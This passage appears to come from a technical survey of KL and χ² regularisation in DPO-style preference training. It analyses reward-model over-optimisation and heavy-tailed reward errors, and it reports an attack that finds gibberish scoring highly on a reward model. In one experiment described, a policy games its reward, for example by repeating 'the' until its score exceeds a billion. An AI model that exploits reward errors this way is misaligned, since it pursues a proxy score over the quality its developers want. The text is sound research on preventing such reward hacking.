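Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already made the comparison at equal KL for reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement, and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of responses. They then used PPO to optimise GPT-3 policies against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

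In one experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty using a policy and a proxy reward model, each with 1.2 billion parameters. At a given KL from the starting model, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores, but the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a lower KL, much as stopping it early would have done. They therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

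They caution that this result could depend heavily on hyperparameters. PPO itself also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, so even their runs without a KL penalty had some control over drift. This limit slowed the growth of KL and appeared to cause less over-optimisation than the penalty did, for reasons they could not explain.

A KL penalty provides early stopping automatically, which is useful when engineers can't measure true quality during training. But if that is all it does, it can't make the model better than its best unpenalised checkpoint. If HyPO's penalty works this way, a well-timed DPO checkpoint should match HyPO's results.

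Later practitioners have mostly adjusted the penalty to how reliable the reward is. In PPO experiments on programming problems, Xu and colleagues made the reference model a slow-moving average of the policy's weights, because they found that a fixed reference could hold the policy too close to its starting point. On the APPS benchmark, this raised the share of interview-level problems solved within five attempts from 14.6% to 18.0%. It made almost no difference in dialogue, where an independent reward model's score went from 0.716 to 0.718. The programming rewards came from running the code on test cases, so they had less error for a penalty to guard against.

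There is still a case for some regularisation in preference training, where the reward is learned. In the September 2026 edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert still writes that RLHF requires regularisation because its reward is at best a proxy for what people want. Nguyen and colleagues agree that explicit KL penalties on new samples prevent drift, but they object to the compute that sampling requires and to the methods' sensitivity to their settings.

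### What fresh labels add

HyPO uses new samples only to estimate the KL divergence from the reference model, which cannot correct a mistaken reward. Online and iterative methods can correct one because they also collect judgements of their new samples.

Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiments suggest that additional labelled comparisons matter more than the KL penalty. Training the proxy reward model on more comparisons raised the policies' gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, while a stronger penalty only changed where the run stopped. Repeating the same comparisons for four epochs didn't improve the gold score, but a single pass over four times as much data improved it substantially.

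The SafeRLHF experiments described earlier support the same conclusion. To put safety before helpfulness, Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful answer in a pair if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They trained all the models in the table from the version they had first fine-tuned on safe answers. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, the official model released for this dataset.

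| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the dataset's pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Each round of iterative DPO used newly written and labelled responses, and the resulting model became the reference for the next round. The first round used the same reference model as ordinary DPO, and each later round used one that had already moved away from it. A stronger constraint towards the original model therefore can't explain the rise in safety. However, each round supplied both new responses and new labels, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

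Removing pairs from the original data raised safety by 24 points without any new samples or labels. Each remaining pair contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one, so every label was about safety. This agrees with the refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues, where pairs of clearly different answers also worked best. Removing pairs also reduced helpfulness, because the pairs that taught the model to be useful were those with two safe answers.

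On Anthropic's dialogue data, iterative DPO performed better than ordinary DPO but worse than PPO. An independent reward model scored DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. When GPT-4 compared answers, it preferred PPO to DPO by 42% to 30%, with the rest tied, and PPO to iterative DPO by 36% to 28%.

Programming was much harder for DPO, even though test cases made the labels nearly perfect. On introductory APPS problems, iterative DPO lowered Code Llama 34B's success rate from 38.6% to 34.2%, while PPO raised it to 44.4%. On CodeContests, a harder set, the starting model solved 15.2% of the test problems. After ordinary DPO, it solved none and produced a lot of meaningless code, while iterative DPO reached 3.2% and PPO reached 22.4%. Accurate labels on new samples were evidently not enough, although some of the APPS pairs came partly from outside the model. When it found no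 correct program for a problem, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer.

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline alignment more directly in 2024. As Nguyen and colleagues summarise their results, both kinds of method over-optimised as the KL grew, but the offline methods lost more quality. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the gap. Song and colleagues report that the study concluded on-policy sampling is indispensable, and they offer their own theorems as an explanation. But in those theorems the gap comes from poor coverage, which Tang and colleagues had found unconvincing as an explanation. The two can be reconciled only if the experiments' measures of coverage failed to capture how well the single worst-covered response was covered, which is what the theorems depend on.

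### Importance sampling instead of new samples

If generating responses is too slow, reweighting the existing ones can be a substitute. Importance sampling multiplies each sample from the reference policy by π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so responses that are more likely under the current policy than under the reference count for more. Averages over the weighted samples then match averages over the policy's own samples, as long as the reference can produce everything the policy produces. IS-DPO, described earlier, therefore weights each pair by the product of its two responses' ratios. Nguyen and colleagues prove that DPO's squared term, weighted in this way, has the gradient of the reverse KL.

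The idea was tested on a problem with four actions, where every gradient could be computed exactly. At large β, the policy stayed near the reference, and the gradient of DPO's squared term pointed in nearly the same direction as the true KL gradient. At small β, the two gradients diverged and could point in opposing directions. With importance weights, they stayed closely aligned at every β from 0.05 to 1.

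The weighted estimate has high variance. Suppose we estimate the reverse KL of policy B from 50 samples of the reference policy. "Vienna" has a weight of 45 and appears once on average. About 36% of the time it does not appear, and the estimate is close to −0.2. If it appears once, the estimate is near the true value of 3.2, and if it appears twice, the estimate is more than twice as large. Long responses increase the variance because their weights are products over tokens. If each token is 10% more likely under the policy than under the reference, a 50-token response has a weight of 117, and a pair of such responses has a weight of nearly 14,000.

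IS-DPO therefore caps the weights, which adds some bias but improves stability. (The paper's formula takes the larger of the weight and the cap, but its description makes clear that it should take the smaller.) In the summarisation experiments, a cap of about 2.7 gave the highest win rate against the preferred summaries in the data, around 92%. It also gave the highest KL among the caps tested. A higher cap allows larger updates, but if it is too high, a few pairs dominate training.

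Reweighting cannot add information about answers missing from the labelled data. For the pair "Canberra" over "Sydney", the IS-DPO weight is 0.36 under policy A and 0.004 under policy B, so a model drifting towards policy B would learn increasingly slowly from this pair. Nguyen and colleagues regard this slowdown as a benefit, since training stops before the model can extrapolate further. But IS-DPO would have no gradient to push "Vienna" back down, whereas HyPO would sample "Vienna" and penalise it.

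IS-DPO improved modestly on DPO in chat. On Anthropic's dialogue data, its answers beat the dataset's preferred ones 74.0% of the time according to GPT-4, compared with 71.1% for DPO. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 6.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 5.8% for DPO and 6.9% for χPO. Its MT-Bench score was 5.44, compared with 5.39 for DPO.

### Replacing the reverse KL with a likelihood term

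Jiang and colleagues took a different approach in 2023 with maximum preference optimisation (MPO). The reverse KL needs samples from the current policy, so they replaced it with the log-likelihood of the data used to train the reference model. MPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one while continuing to train on that data. The continued training acts as an approximate forward-KL penalty and requires neither new samples nor a copy of the reference model.

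In one experiment, Mistral 7B was fine-tuned on mathematics problems and then trained on Anthropic's dialogue preferences. Its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test fell from 64.8% to 58.9% with DPO and to 58.5% with IPO, but rose to 67.1% with MPO. In a similar experiment, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, was 84.1% before preference training, 80.1% after DPO and 86.1% after MPO.

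MPO outperformed the reference model on both tests, which a penalty for diverging from that model wouldn't explain. The likelihood term kept training the model on mathematics and HellaSwag examples, so part of the gain probably comes from this extra training. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may overfit this data and that they didn't test different strengths of the penalty.

A forward-KL penalty would favour policy A, whose forward KL is about 0.5, over policy B, whose forward KL is about 2.7, because policy B has taken so much probability away from the reference's usual answers. The forward KL is much less sensitive than the reverse KL to a small amount of probability on very strange answers, as the example in the derivation of DPO showed.

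## A four-response example in which exact KL regularisation fails

The failures of DPO described so far could be blamed on a KL penalty that was missing or badly estimated. Huang and colleagues argue that the penalty itself is too weak, so a policy that optimises the KL-regularised objective exactly can still over-optimise. Their example has a single prompt and four responses:

- a₀ is a safe response with a true reward of 0.5, and the reference policy gives it half of the probability.
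- a₁ is excellent, with a true reward of 1, but rare.
- a₂ is just as rare and worthless, with a true reward of 0.
- a₃ is common and also worthless.

With n comparisons in the data, a₁ and a₂ each have a reference probability of 1/(2n). The reward model can represent only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of a₁ and a₂.

With n = 10, the comparisons contain 20 responses sampled from the reference policy, and about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰) none of them is a₁ or a₂. The comparisons then involve only a₀ and a₃, on which the two reward functions agree, so both fit equally well. Suppose training selects the wrong one. The table shows the optimal policies for this reward at β = 0.1 under the usual KL penalty and under a mixed penalty that adds the χ² divergence, defined below.

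| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Fitted reward | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Reference policy | 50% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 0.300 |
| Optimum with KL | 6.3% | 0.004% | 93.7% | 0.03% | 0.032 |
| Optimum with KL and χ² | 72.3% | 0.2% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.364 |
| Always a₀ | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.500 |

The KL row follows from the closed-form optimum, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β). This factor is e⁵, or 148, for a₀ and e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for a₂, so a₂ ends up more probable than a₀ even though it is ten times rarer under the reference policy.

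No algorithm could be expected to find a₁ from these data, but the data cover a₀ well, and a policy that always gave a₀ would have an average reward of 0.5. The KL-regularised policy's average reward is far below that, and far below the reference policy's. Under KL regularisation, both labelled responses lose probability, as in likelihood displacement, whereas the mixed penalty raises the probability of a₀. The calculation applies to both DPO and RLHF with an explicit reward model, because it uses only the fitted reward and the exact optimum.

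### How far each penalty lets a probability grow

The reverse KL is the average of z log z over the reference policy's samples, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The χ² divergence is the average of (z − 1)²/2 over the same samples, so it grows much faster than the KL when z is large.

At the optimum, the marginal penalty on each response equals its reward, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Up to such a constant, r/β equals log z with KL alone and z + log z with both penalties. Raising a response's ratio z from 10 to 100 therefore requires 2.3β more reward with KL alone, but over 92β more with both penalties.

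If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ratio can grow to about exp(R/β) under KL but only to about 1 + R/β under the mixed penalty, apart from constant factors. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. Much of this difference doesn't appear in the example with n = 10, because a response that starts at 5% can become at most 20 times as likely. With n = 1,000, a₂ starts at 0.05%. At β = 0.1, KL regularisation makes it 257 times as likely (13%), while the mixed penalty makes it about six times as likely (0.3%).

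### What tuning β can repair

The table is not quite a fair comparison, because the mixed penalty is always stronger at the same β. Most of the gap disappears if each policy uses the β that works best for it in this unlucky case. The KL-regularised policy then reaches an average true reward of 0.335, at a β of about 0.56, and the mixed policy reaches 0.373, at a β of about 0.14.

Huang and colleagues show that at any β up to 1/(2 log n), the KL-regularised policy gives a₂ so much probability that its shortfall against always answering a₀ does not shrink as n grows. In the one-prompt example, however, twice that limit, β = 1/log n, works well. There a₂ is only 1/√n times as probable as a₀, and a₃ is about equally improbable, so the shortfall is roughly 1/√n. With n = 1,000 and the best β for each penalty, the shortfall is 0.030 with KL and about 0.003 with the mixed penalty.

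To rule out every β, the proof needs another prompt, on which a₀ is better than the other responses by only about 0.35/log n. A policy can learn such a small difference only if β is small. At β = 1/(2 log n), for instance, the KL-regularised policy gives a₀ a probability of two thirds on this prompt, and at any larger β it gives less. Since the same β applies to both prompts, the policy shifts towards a₂ on the original prompt if β is small and learns too little on the new one if β is large.

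The shortfall is then at least 0.043/log n at every β, with a probability of at least 6% over the draw of the data. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of comparisons, whereas the mixed penalty has a shortfall of order 1/√n, which halves with four times as many comparisons. But the constant in the KL bound is small. With a million comparisons, the bound is about 0.003 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

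### How much bad luck the example needs

The proof also breaks the tie between the two reward functions adversarially. If training chose between them at random, half the time the KL-regularised policy would put 94% of its probability on the excellent a₁, with an average true reward of 0.968. Averaged over both choices, its reward would be 0.500, the same as always answering a₀ and slightly above the mixed policy's 0.492. The example therefore shows that KL regularisation can do badly in the worst case, but it does no worse on average.

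This balance comes from having one good and one bad rare response. If only one of ten rare responses were good, a random choice among the tied reward functions would usually be wrong. Language models also have a huge number of rare responses. A learned reward is bound to overrate some of them, and the optimal policy moves its probability to those, so optimisation can cause the same failure without an adversary.

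The failure also depends on the restriction to two reward functions. Neither assigns 0.5 to both unseen responses, although a function that did would fit the data just as well. With that reward, the KL-regularised policy would answer a₀ 83% of the time and have an average true reward of 0.498. A neural network could represent this averaged reward, but nothing in the loss would favour it. Huang and colleagues use the same construction to show that DPO with an added supervised loss can fail when the class of reward functions does not contain such averages.

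### The coverage coefficient

The χ² divergence is useful here because it measures how far errors in the learned reward can carry over to a new policy. Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient of a policy as

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

which equals 1 plus twice the χ² divergence. It averages the ratio over the policy's own samples, whereas the coverage constants of Song and colleagues take the largest ratio. In the example with n = 10, the coefficient is 1 for the reference policy, 2 for always answering a₀ and 20 for always answering a₁. It is 17.6 for the KL-regularised policy and 2.4 for the mixed one.

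Suppose that the learned reward has a mean squared error of ε² on the reference policy's samples. The average error on another policy's samples is the average over the reference policy's samples of z times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the average of z² times ε². The average of z² under the reference policy is the average of z under π, so

average absolute error under π ≤ √(C(π) ε²).

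(The paper states this for differences in reward between two responses.)

In the earlier case, one overrated, very rare answer inflated a policy's average reward by 1 point, although the KL was only 1 nat. The coverage coefficient there is about 2,200, and this bound is exactly 1 point, equal to the inflation. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty for this policy is only 0.1 points, a tenth of the inflation, while the χ² penalty is about 110 points.

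### Guarantees for one policy and for all policies

As in the analysis behind HyPO, a learned policy's shortfall against another policy π* depends on how much the learned reward underestimates π* and overestimates the learned policy. The coverage coefficient of π* limits the underestimate, but the learned policy's own coefficient is not known in advance. Without further protection, a guarantee must use the worst coefficient of any policy that training could produce, which is called all-policy concentrability. Under single-policy concentrability, the guarantee depends only on the coverage of π*, so the learned policy does about as well as any policy that the data cover well.

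A χ² penalty does this by cancelling the learned policy's error. Up to a constant, the penalty is βC/2, and the difference √(Cε²) − βC/2 is at most ε²/(2β), however large C is. When a policy's coefficient is very large, the penalty exceeds any gain the policy could get from errors in the reward. This is a form of pessimism, because the penalty lowers a policy's estimated value by roughly the amount of uncertainty left by the data.

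The price is a bias against π* itself, which also pays the penalty. The total shortfall is at most a constant times

√(C(π*) ε²) + β C(π*) + ε²/β.

Increasing β increases the bias but reduces over-optimisation. Setting β to √(ε²/C(π*)) balances the two, and the sum is then of the same order as its first term. Because C(π*) is unknown in practice, β can instead be set proportional to 1/√n. This works for every π*, but the shortfall then grows with C(π*) rather than its square root.

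### From the mixed penalty to χPO

χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO) builds the mixed penalty into a loss on preference pairs, in the same way that DPO builds in KL. Under the mixed penalty, the reward that makes π optimal is

r(x, y) = β(z + log z) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, as it does in DPO. With φ(z) = z + log z, and with z_w and z_l as the ratios of the preferred and the rejected response, the loss for a pair is

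−log σ(clip(βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l))).

The clip function restricts the difference to the range [−2R, 2R], where R is the largest possible true reward. Apart from clipping, χPO differs from DPO only by replacing log z with z + log z.

The formula needs the logarithm because the optimal policy under χ² alone can give a response zero probability, and the relation between reward and ratio then no longer holds. Multiplying log z by any constant above 0 and up to 1 gives the same guarantee.

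The added z makes the loss depend on the overall level of the labelled responses' probabilities. Policy A, which mostly answers "Canberra", and policy B, which mostly answers "Vienna", have the same DPO loss, but at β = 0.1 their χPO losses are 0.521 and 0.582. But the χPO loss still contains no term for "Vienna", and policy B's loss is still lower than the reference policy's loss of 0.693.

Theorem 3.1 of the χPO paper therefore has to assume that, for every policy training could produce, the implicit rewards of any two responses to the same prompt differ by at most V, even if the responses are outside the data. For policy B, the gap between "Vienna" and "Sydney" is 0.77 under DPO's implicit reward and 5.3 under χPO's. If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a limit of V = 2 would exclude policy B but not the mixed optimum. The clipping in the loss acts only on labelled pairs, so it doesn't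 enforce this limit on "Vienna".

The theorem makes four other assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The reference policy generated both responses in every pair.
- The network can represent the policy that is optimal for the true reward under the mixed penalty.
- Training finds the policy with the lowest loss.

With a well-chosen β, the shortfall against π* is then, with high probability, at most a constant times

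V e^(2R) √(C(π*) log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

The exponential factor makes the bound useless as a guide to how much data to collect. The required number of comparisons, n, grows with the square of this factor, and that square is about 55 for R = 1 and nearly 500 million for R = 5. Huang and colleagues attribute the factor to the Bradley–Terry model and note that all earlier analyses share it. When two responses differ in reward by 5, annotators choose the better one 99.3% of the time, and when they differ by 6, 99.8% of the time, so their choices are little help in measuring large differences. However, the exponent does not contain 1/β, unlike the one in KL's limit on z.

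Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, preferences can be cyclic, so that people prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. No algorithm can then have a single-policy guarantee. Huang and colleagues prove this with two problems. The data cover a best policy well in both, but every algorithm fails on at least one of them, however much data it has.

The same penalty works with an explicit reward model. Their χ²-RLHF replaces the KL penalty in the reinforcement learning objective with a smoothed χ² penalty, and its guarantee does not depend on V. The choice of divergence therefore matters separately from the choice between DPO and RLHF.

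### Summarisation experiments

To test χPO, Huang and colleagues trained a 1B Pythia model on the TL;DR summarisation data and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. The table gives win rates at the end of training, averaged over three seeds, with standard errors in brackets.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% (1.3) | 55.8% (2.1) |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% (0.6) | 50.3% (0.8) |
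| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% (1.6) | 38.0% (0.7) |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% (1.6) | 14.7% (3.9) |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% (2.3) | 3.4% (1.5) |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% (0.8) | 0.5% (0.2) |

χPO is much less sensitive to its settings. At β = 0.005, DPO's summaries almost never beat the baseline after four epochs, while χPO's win about half the time. During a two-epoch run, DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch and then fell, while χPO's kept rising before levelling off in the last epoch.

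At their best settings, the two methods are practically tied, at 56.5% and 55.8%, so there is little evidence that χPO can produce a better model than well-tuned DPO. χPO also stayed much closer to the reference policy at the same β. As with HyPO, there is no comparison at equal KL, so it is unclear whether χPO does more than limit the drift.

χPO's win rate fell by 8 points between two and four epochs at β = 0.05 but hardly changed at β = 0.005. This does not fit the theory well, because the theory predicts more over-optimisation at the smaller β. However, β also scales the gradient, so the runs at 0.005 may have trained more slowly.

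### When the data come from another policy

The χ² penalty measures uncertainty by the reference policy's probabilities, which makes sense only if that policy produced the data. Otherwise, a response that is common under the reference policy looks well covered even if it is absent from the preference pairs, and a rare one looks uncertain even if it is common in the pairs.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* demonstrates this with three possible responses. When the data came from the reference policy, χPO outperformed DPO. When the data came from a different policy, χPO discounted an accurate, high estimate for the best response and chose a worse one that was more likely under the reference policy. The paper proposes an ensemble method that does not require knowing which policy generated the data.

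This assumption often fails in practice. The TL;DR comparisons date from 2020 and the Pythia models from 2023, so the reference policy in the summarisation experiments cannot have written the summaries. The theorem alone therefore can't explain χPO's robustness on TL;DR, though the reference policy had at least been fine-tuned on summaries from the same task. Recipes like Olmo 3's, which take both responses from other models, also violate the assumption.

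### The case for KL

Recent theoretical results are more favourable to KL. They mostly concern offline contextual bandits, in which an algorithm learns to choose a response to each prompt from a fixed set of scored responses. These papers usually write η for 1/β and assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that single-policy coverage is enough for reverse KL. Its algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(βε) to bring the shortfall below ε, whereas learning without regularisation needs 1/ε². The paper also extends the result to preference pairs.

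The algorithm, KL-PCB, keeps the KL penalty but makes the reward pessimistic by subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each response's estimated reward. It then applies the usual closed-form optimum. In the four-response example, if both unseen responses had a fitted reward of 0, the lowest possible, the KL-regularised policy at β = 0.1 would choose a₀ 99.3% of the time and have an average true reward of 0.497. This is higher than the average true reward under the mixed χ² penalty with the wrong reward.

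Without pessimism, the bound in the proof depends on the squared reward error under some policy between the true optimum and the learned policy, and the data may cover that policy badly. Pessimism makes every error an underestimate, so moving from the true optimum towards the learned policy shifts probability away from the responses with the largest underestimates. The squared error is therefore largest at the true optimum, and the data need to cover only that policy well.

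This result is compatible with the four-response example, in which the reward had no such allowance. It shows that pessimism can come from the reward instead of the divergence. The allowance is difficult to compute for language models. Zhao and colleagues mention heuristics that approximate it for neural networks. Huang and colleagues consider this kind of uncertainty bonus impossible to implement faithfully in a large language model, so they changed the loss instead.

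Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, sharpen the analysis for problems with S prompts and A responses. Let C* be the largest ratio between the optimal policy and the reference policy. If β is above roughly √(SAC*/n), the shortfall of KL-PCB is about SAC*/(βn), so doubling the data halves it. With a smaller β, the shortfall is about √(SAC*/n), as it would be without regularisation. They prove that no algorithm can do much better in either case. But the bound is of little use for language models, because it counts every possible response separately and A is then extremely large.

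KL regularisation also has guarantees without pessimism, but they need stronger assumptions about the data or include a factor that can be very large. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses the estimated reward directly and still obtains a shortfall that falls as 1/n. Its argument relies on a limit on the ratio between any KL-regularised optimum and the reference policy, which is exp(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1. The same factor appears in the bound that Ji and colleagues quote for this method, and it is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports that reverse-KL results with this fast rate assume that the data cover all policies, include an exponential factor or add pessimism. Its own result for forward KL also uses pessimism.

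These fast rates all apply to the shortfall on the KL-regularised objective, whereas Huang and colleagues measure the shortfall in true reward. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) warns that changing the strength of the penalty changes the objective itself, and that under a very strong penalty the reference policy may be accurate enough without any data. In the four-response example, the reference policy falls 0.407 short of the best possible value of the regularised objective at β = 0.1, but only 0.044 short at β = 1, although its answers are the same. The policy trained on the wrong reward falls 0.061 short at β = 1, so training on these data was worse than not training at all.

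The same caution applies to Zhao and colleagues' result in favour of χ². They prove that χ² regularisation needs neither pessimism nor any coverage condition, and their simulations are consistent with this, but they measure the shortfall on the χ²-regularised objective. They explain that the penalty is strong enough to keep both the optimal and the learned policy close to the reference.

The choice of divergence hardly matters for small changes to a policy. If the probability of one of two equally likely responses rises from 50% to 55%, the KL and χ² divergences are both about 0.005. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) likewise finds that the difference between the two divergences stays well controlled when the available policies cannot move far from the reference, although KL is worse than χ² in the worst case.

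## Heavy-tailed reward errors and the limits of a KL budget

In the four-response example, rewards lay between 0 and 1, so no error could exceed one point. An explicit reward model's scores often have no such limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL penalty still helps when a reward model enormously overrates a few responses. The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

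The measured reward can be written as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if, for responses drawn from the reference policy, the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, for every s > 0, e^(sx) P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows. Otherwise the error is light-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while lognormal distributions and power laws such as P(X > x) = 1/x³ are heavy-tailed.

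A model with a maximum response length can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards are bounded and, strictly speaking, cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed curve fits them well.

### Gaining reward at almost no KL cost

Suppose a reward model gives ordinary responses an average score of 0 but gives one worthless string a score of t. The reference policy writes this string with a tiny probability q. A new policy writes it with probability p and otherwise behaves as before. The average measured reward rises by about pt, and the reverse KL is

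p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

A gain of 10 points requires p = 10/t. The table gives the KL in nats under three assumptions about how rare a string with score t is.

| Score t | New probability p | KL if q = 1/t³ | KL if q = e^(−t) | KL if q = e^(−t²/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 | 500,000 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 | 50 million |

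Under the power law, a more extreme string gives the same gain with less KL, because p shrinks in proportion to 1/t while log(p/q) grows only with log t. Under the exponential, the two effects cancel, so a ten-point gain always takes about ten nats. Under the normal-like tail, the same gain takes more KL as the string becomes more extreme, and eventually exceeds any fixed KL budget.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any reward level and any positive KL limit, some policy exceeds that reward while staying within that limit. If true quality is light-tailed, its average can't rise much when the KL is small, so these policies are little or no better than the reference. This holds whether or not the error is independent of quality.

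The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, reward and KL would more likely both keep growing, perhaps with real gains in quality. They worry more about training that adjusts β to hold the KL at a target, because once the policy can reach extreme scores, giving up some quality to pursue them raises the measured reward without using more KL.

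Kwa and colleagues tried this with PPO on Pythia 1B and a KL target of 0.5. They used a reward model to represent true quality and added an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later its responses contained a very large number of them, and the measured reward passed a billion. They point out that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

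### What light tails guarantee

The contrasting theorem assumes that error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and that quality has no upper limit. As β then approaches zero, the average true quality of the optimal policy grows without limit. The closed-form optimum shows why. Its weight exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) exp(X/β), and if X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. (The tails must in fact be lighter than every exponential, or there is no optimal policy once β is small enough.)

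For example, let true quality V and reward error X be normal with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The optimal policy raises V by 4/β and X by 1/β, at a KL of 2.5/β². With a KL budget of 10 nats, β is 0.5 and true quality rises by 8 points, compared with 8.9 if the reward had no error. The error therefore reduces the gain by about a tenth but does no other harm.

The measured gain here is 10 points, or 3.16 times the square root of the KL. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves an upper bound proportional to the square root of the KL for rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) goes beyond a bound and shows that the sum of the forward and reverse KL exactly determines the gain at the optimum. The same sum appeared earlier in the gap between mean implicit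 rewards.

The weak point is the assumption that reward error is independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in open reward models (described below), yet Gao and colleagues had seen true quality fall as optimisation continued. Kwa and colleagues' explanation is that error and quality depend on each other, so responses with large errors tend to have features people dislike.

They also show that an error averaging zero at every quality level is not enough. Suppose V is normal with variance 1, and X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. The highest measured rewards then come from mediocre responses with lucky errors, so strict selection on U can't raise average quality above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it works out as 1.)

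Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study normal variables that may be correlated. As selection becomes stricter, each extra point of measured reward brings

(Var V + Cov(V, X)) / (Var V + Var X + 2 Cov(V, X))

points of true quality. This is positive whenever quality varies more than the error does. Otherwise it can be negative. With variances of 1 for quality and 4 for error and a covariance of −1.5, each extra point of measured reward lowers true quality by a quarter of a point. Light tails alone therefore don't rule out over-optimisation.

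Dependence between error and quality can also make the effect of heavy tails worse. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, large errors occur mostly in poor responses, and strict selection lowers quality to its minimum instead of returning it to the reference policy's average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had earlier distinguished a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful.

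### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4B OpenAssistant model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 responses written by Llama 2 7B Chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which averages the log ratios of the largest values to a cutoff. For a power law, the estimate settles at a positive value as the cutoff moves.

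The OpenAssistant model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's responses both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution. Llama's responses are closer to what a real reference policy would write, so Kwa and colleagues concluded that Starling's scores are more likely to be light-tailed.

A sample of 16,000 responses is too small to show much about those that occur once in a million, so they also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would raise the average score by 0.026 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. A policy that wrote only the best-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses would have the same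 KL divergence and gain far more. The search covered a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, so a heavier tail is still possible.

A more recent attack found much larger errors. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to find meaningless text that scores highly on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Two versions of the attack produced gibberish that scored 33.6 and 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers and −3.4 for random tokens. The earlier tests, which scored random tokens, would not have revealed these errors.

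These scores don't establish a heavy tail, because the attack used no KL penalty and the theorem depends on how large a score is relative to how rare the text is. Suppose that a string scores 26 points above a policy's usual answers and has the same log-probability as the one found for Starling. Writing it 1% of the time would raise the policy's average score by only 0.26 points and add about 13 nats of KL divergence. Gibberish that is more probable under the reference policy, such as repeated fragments, would add less.

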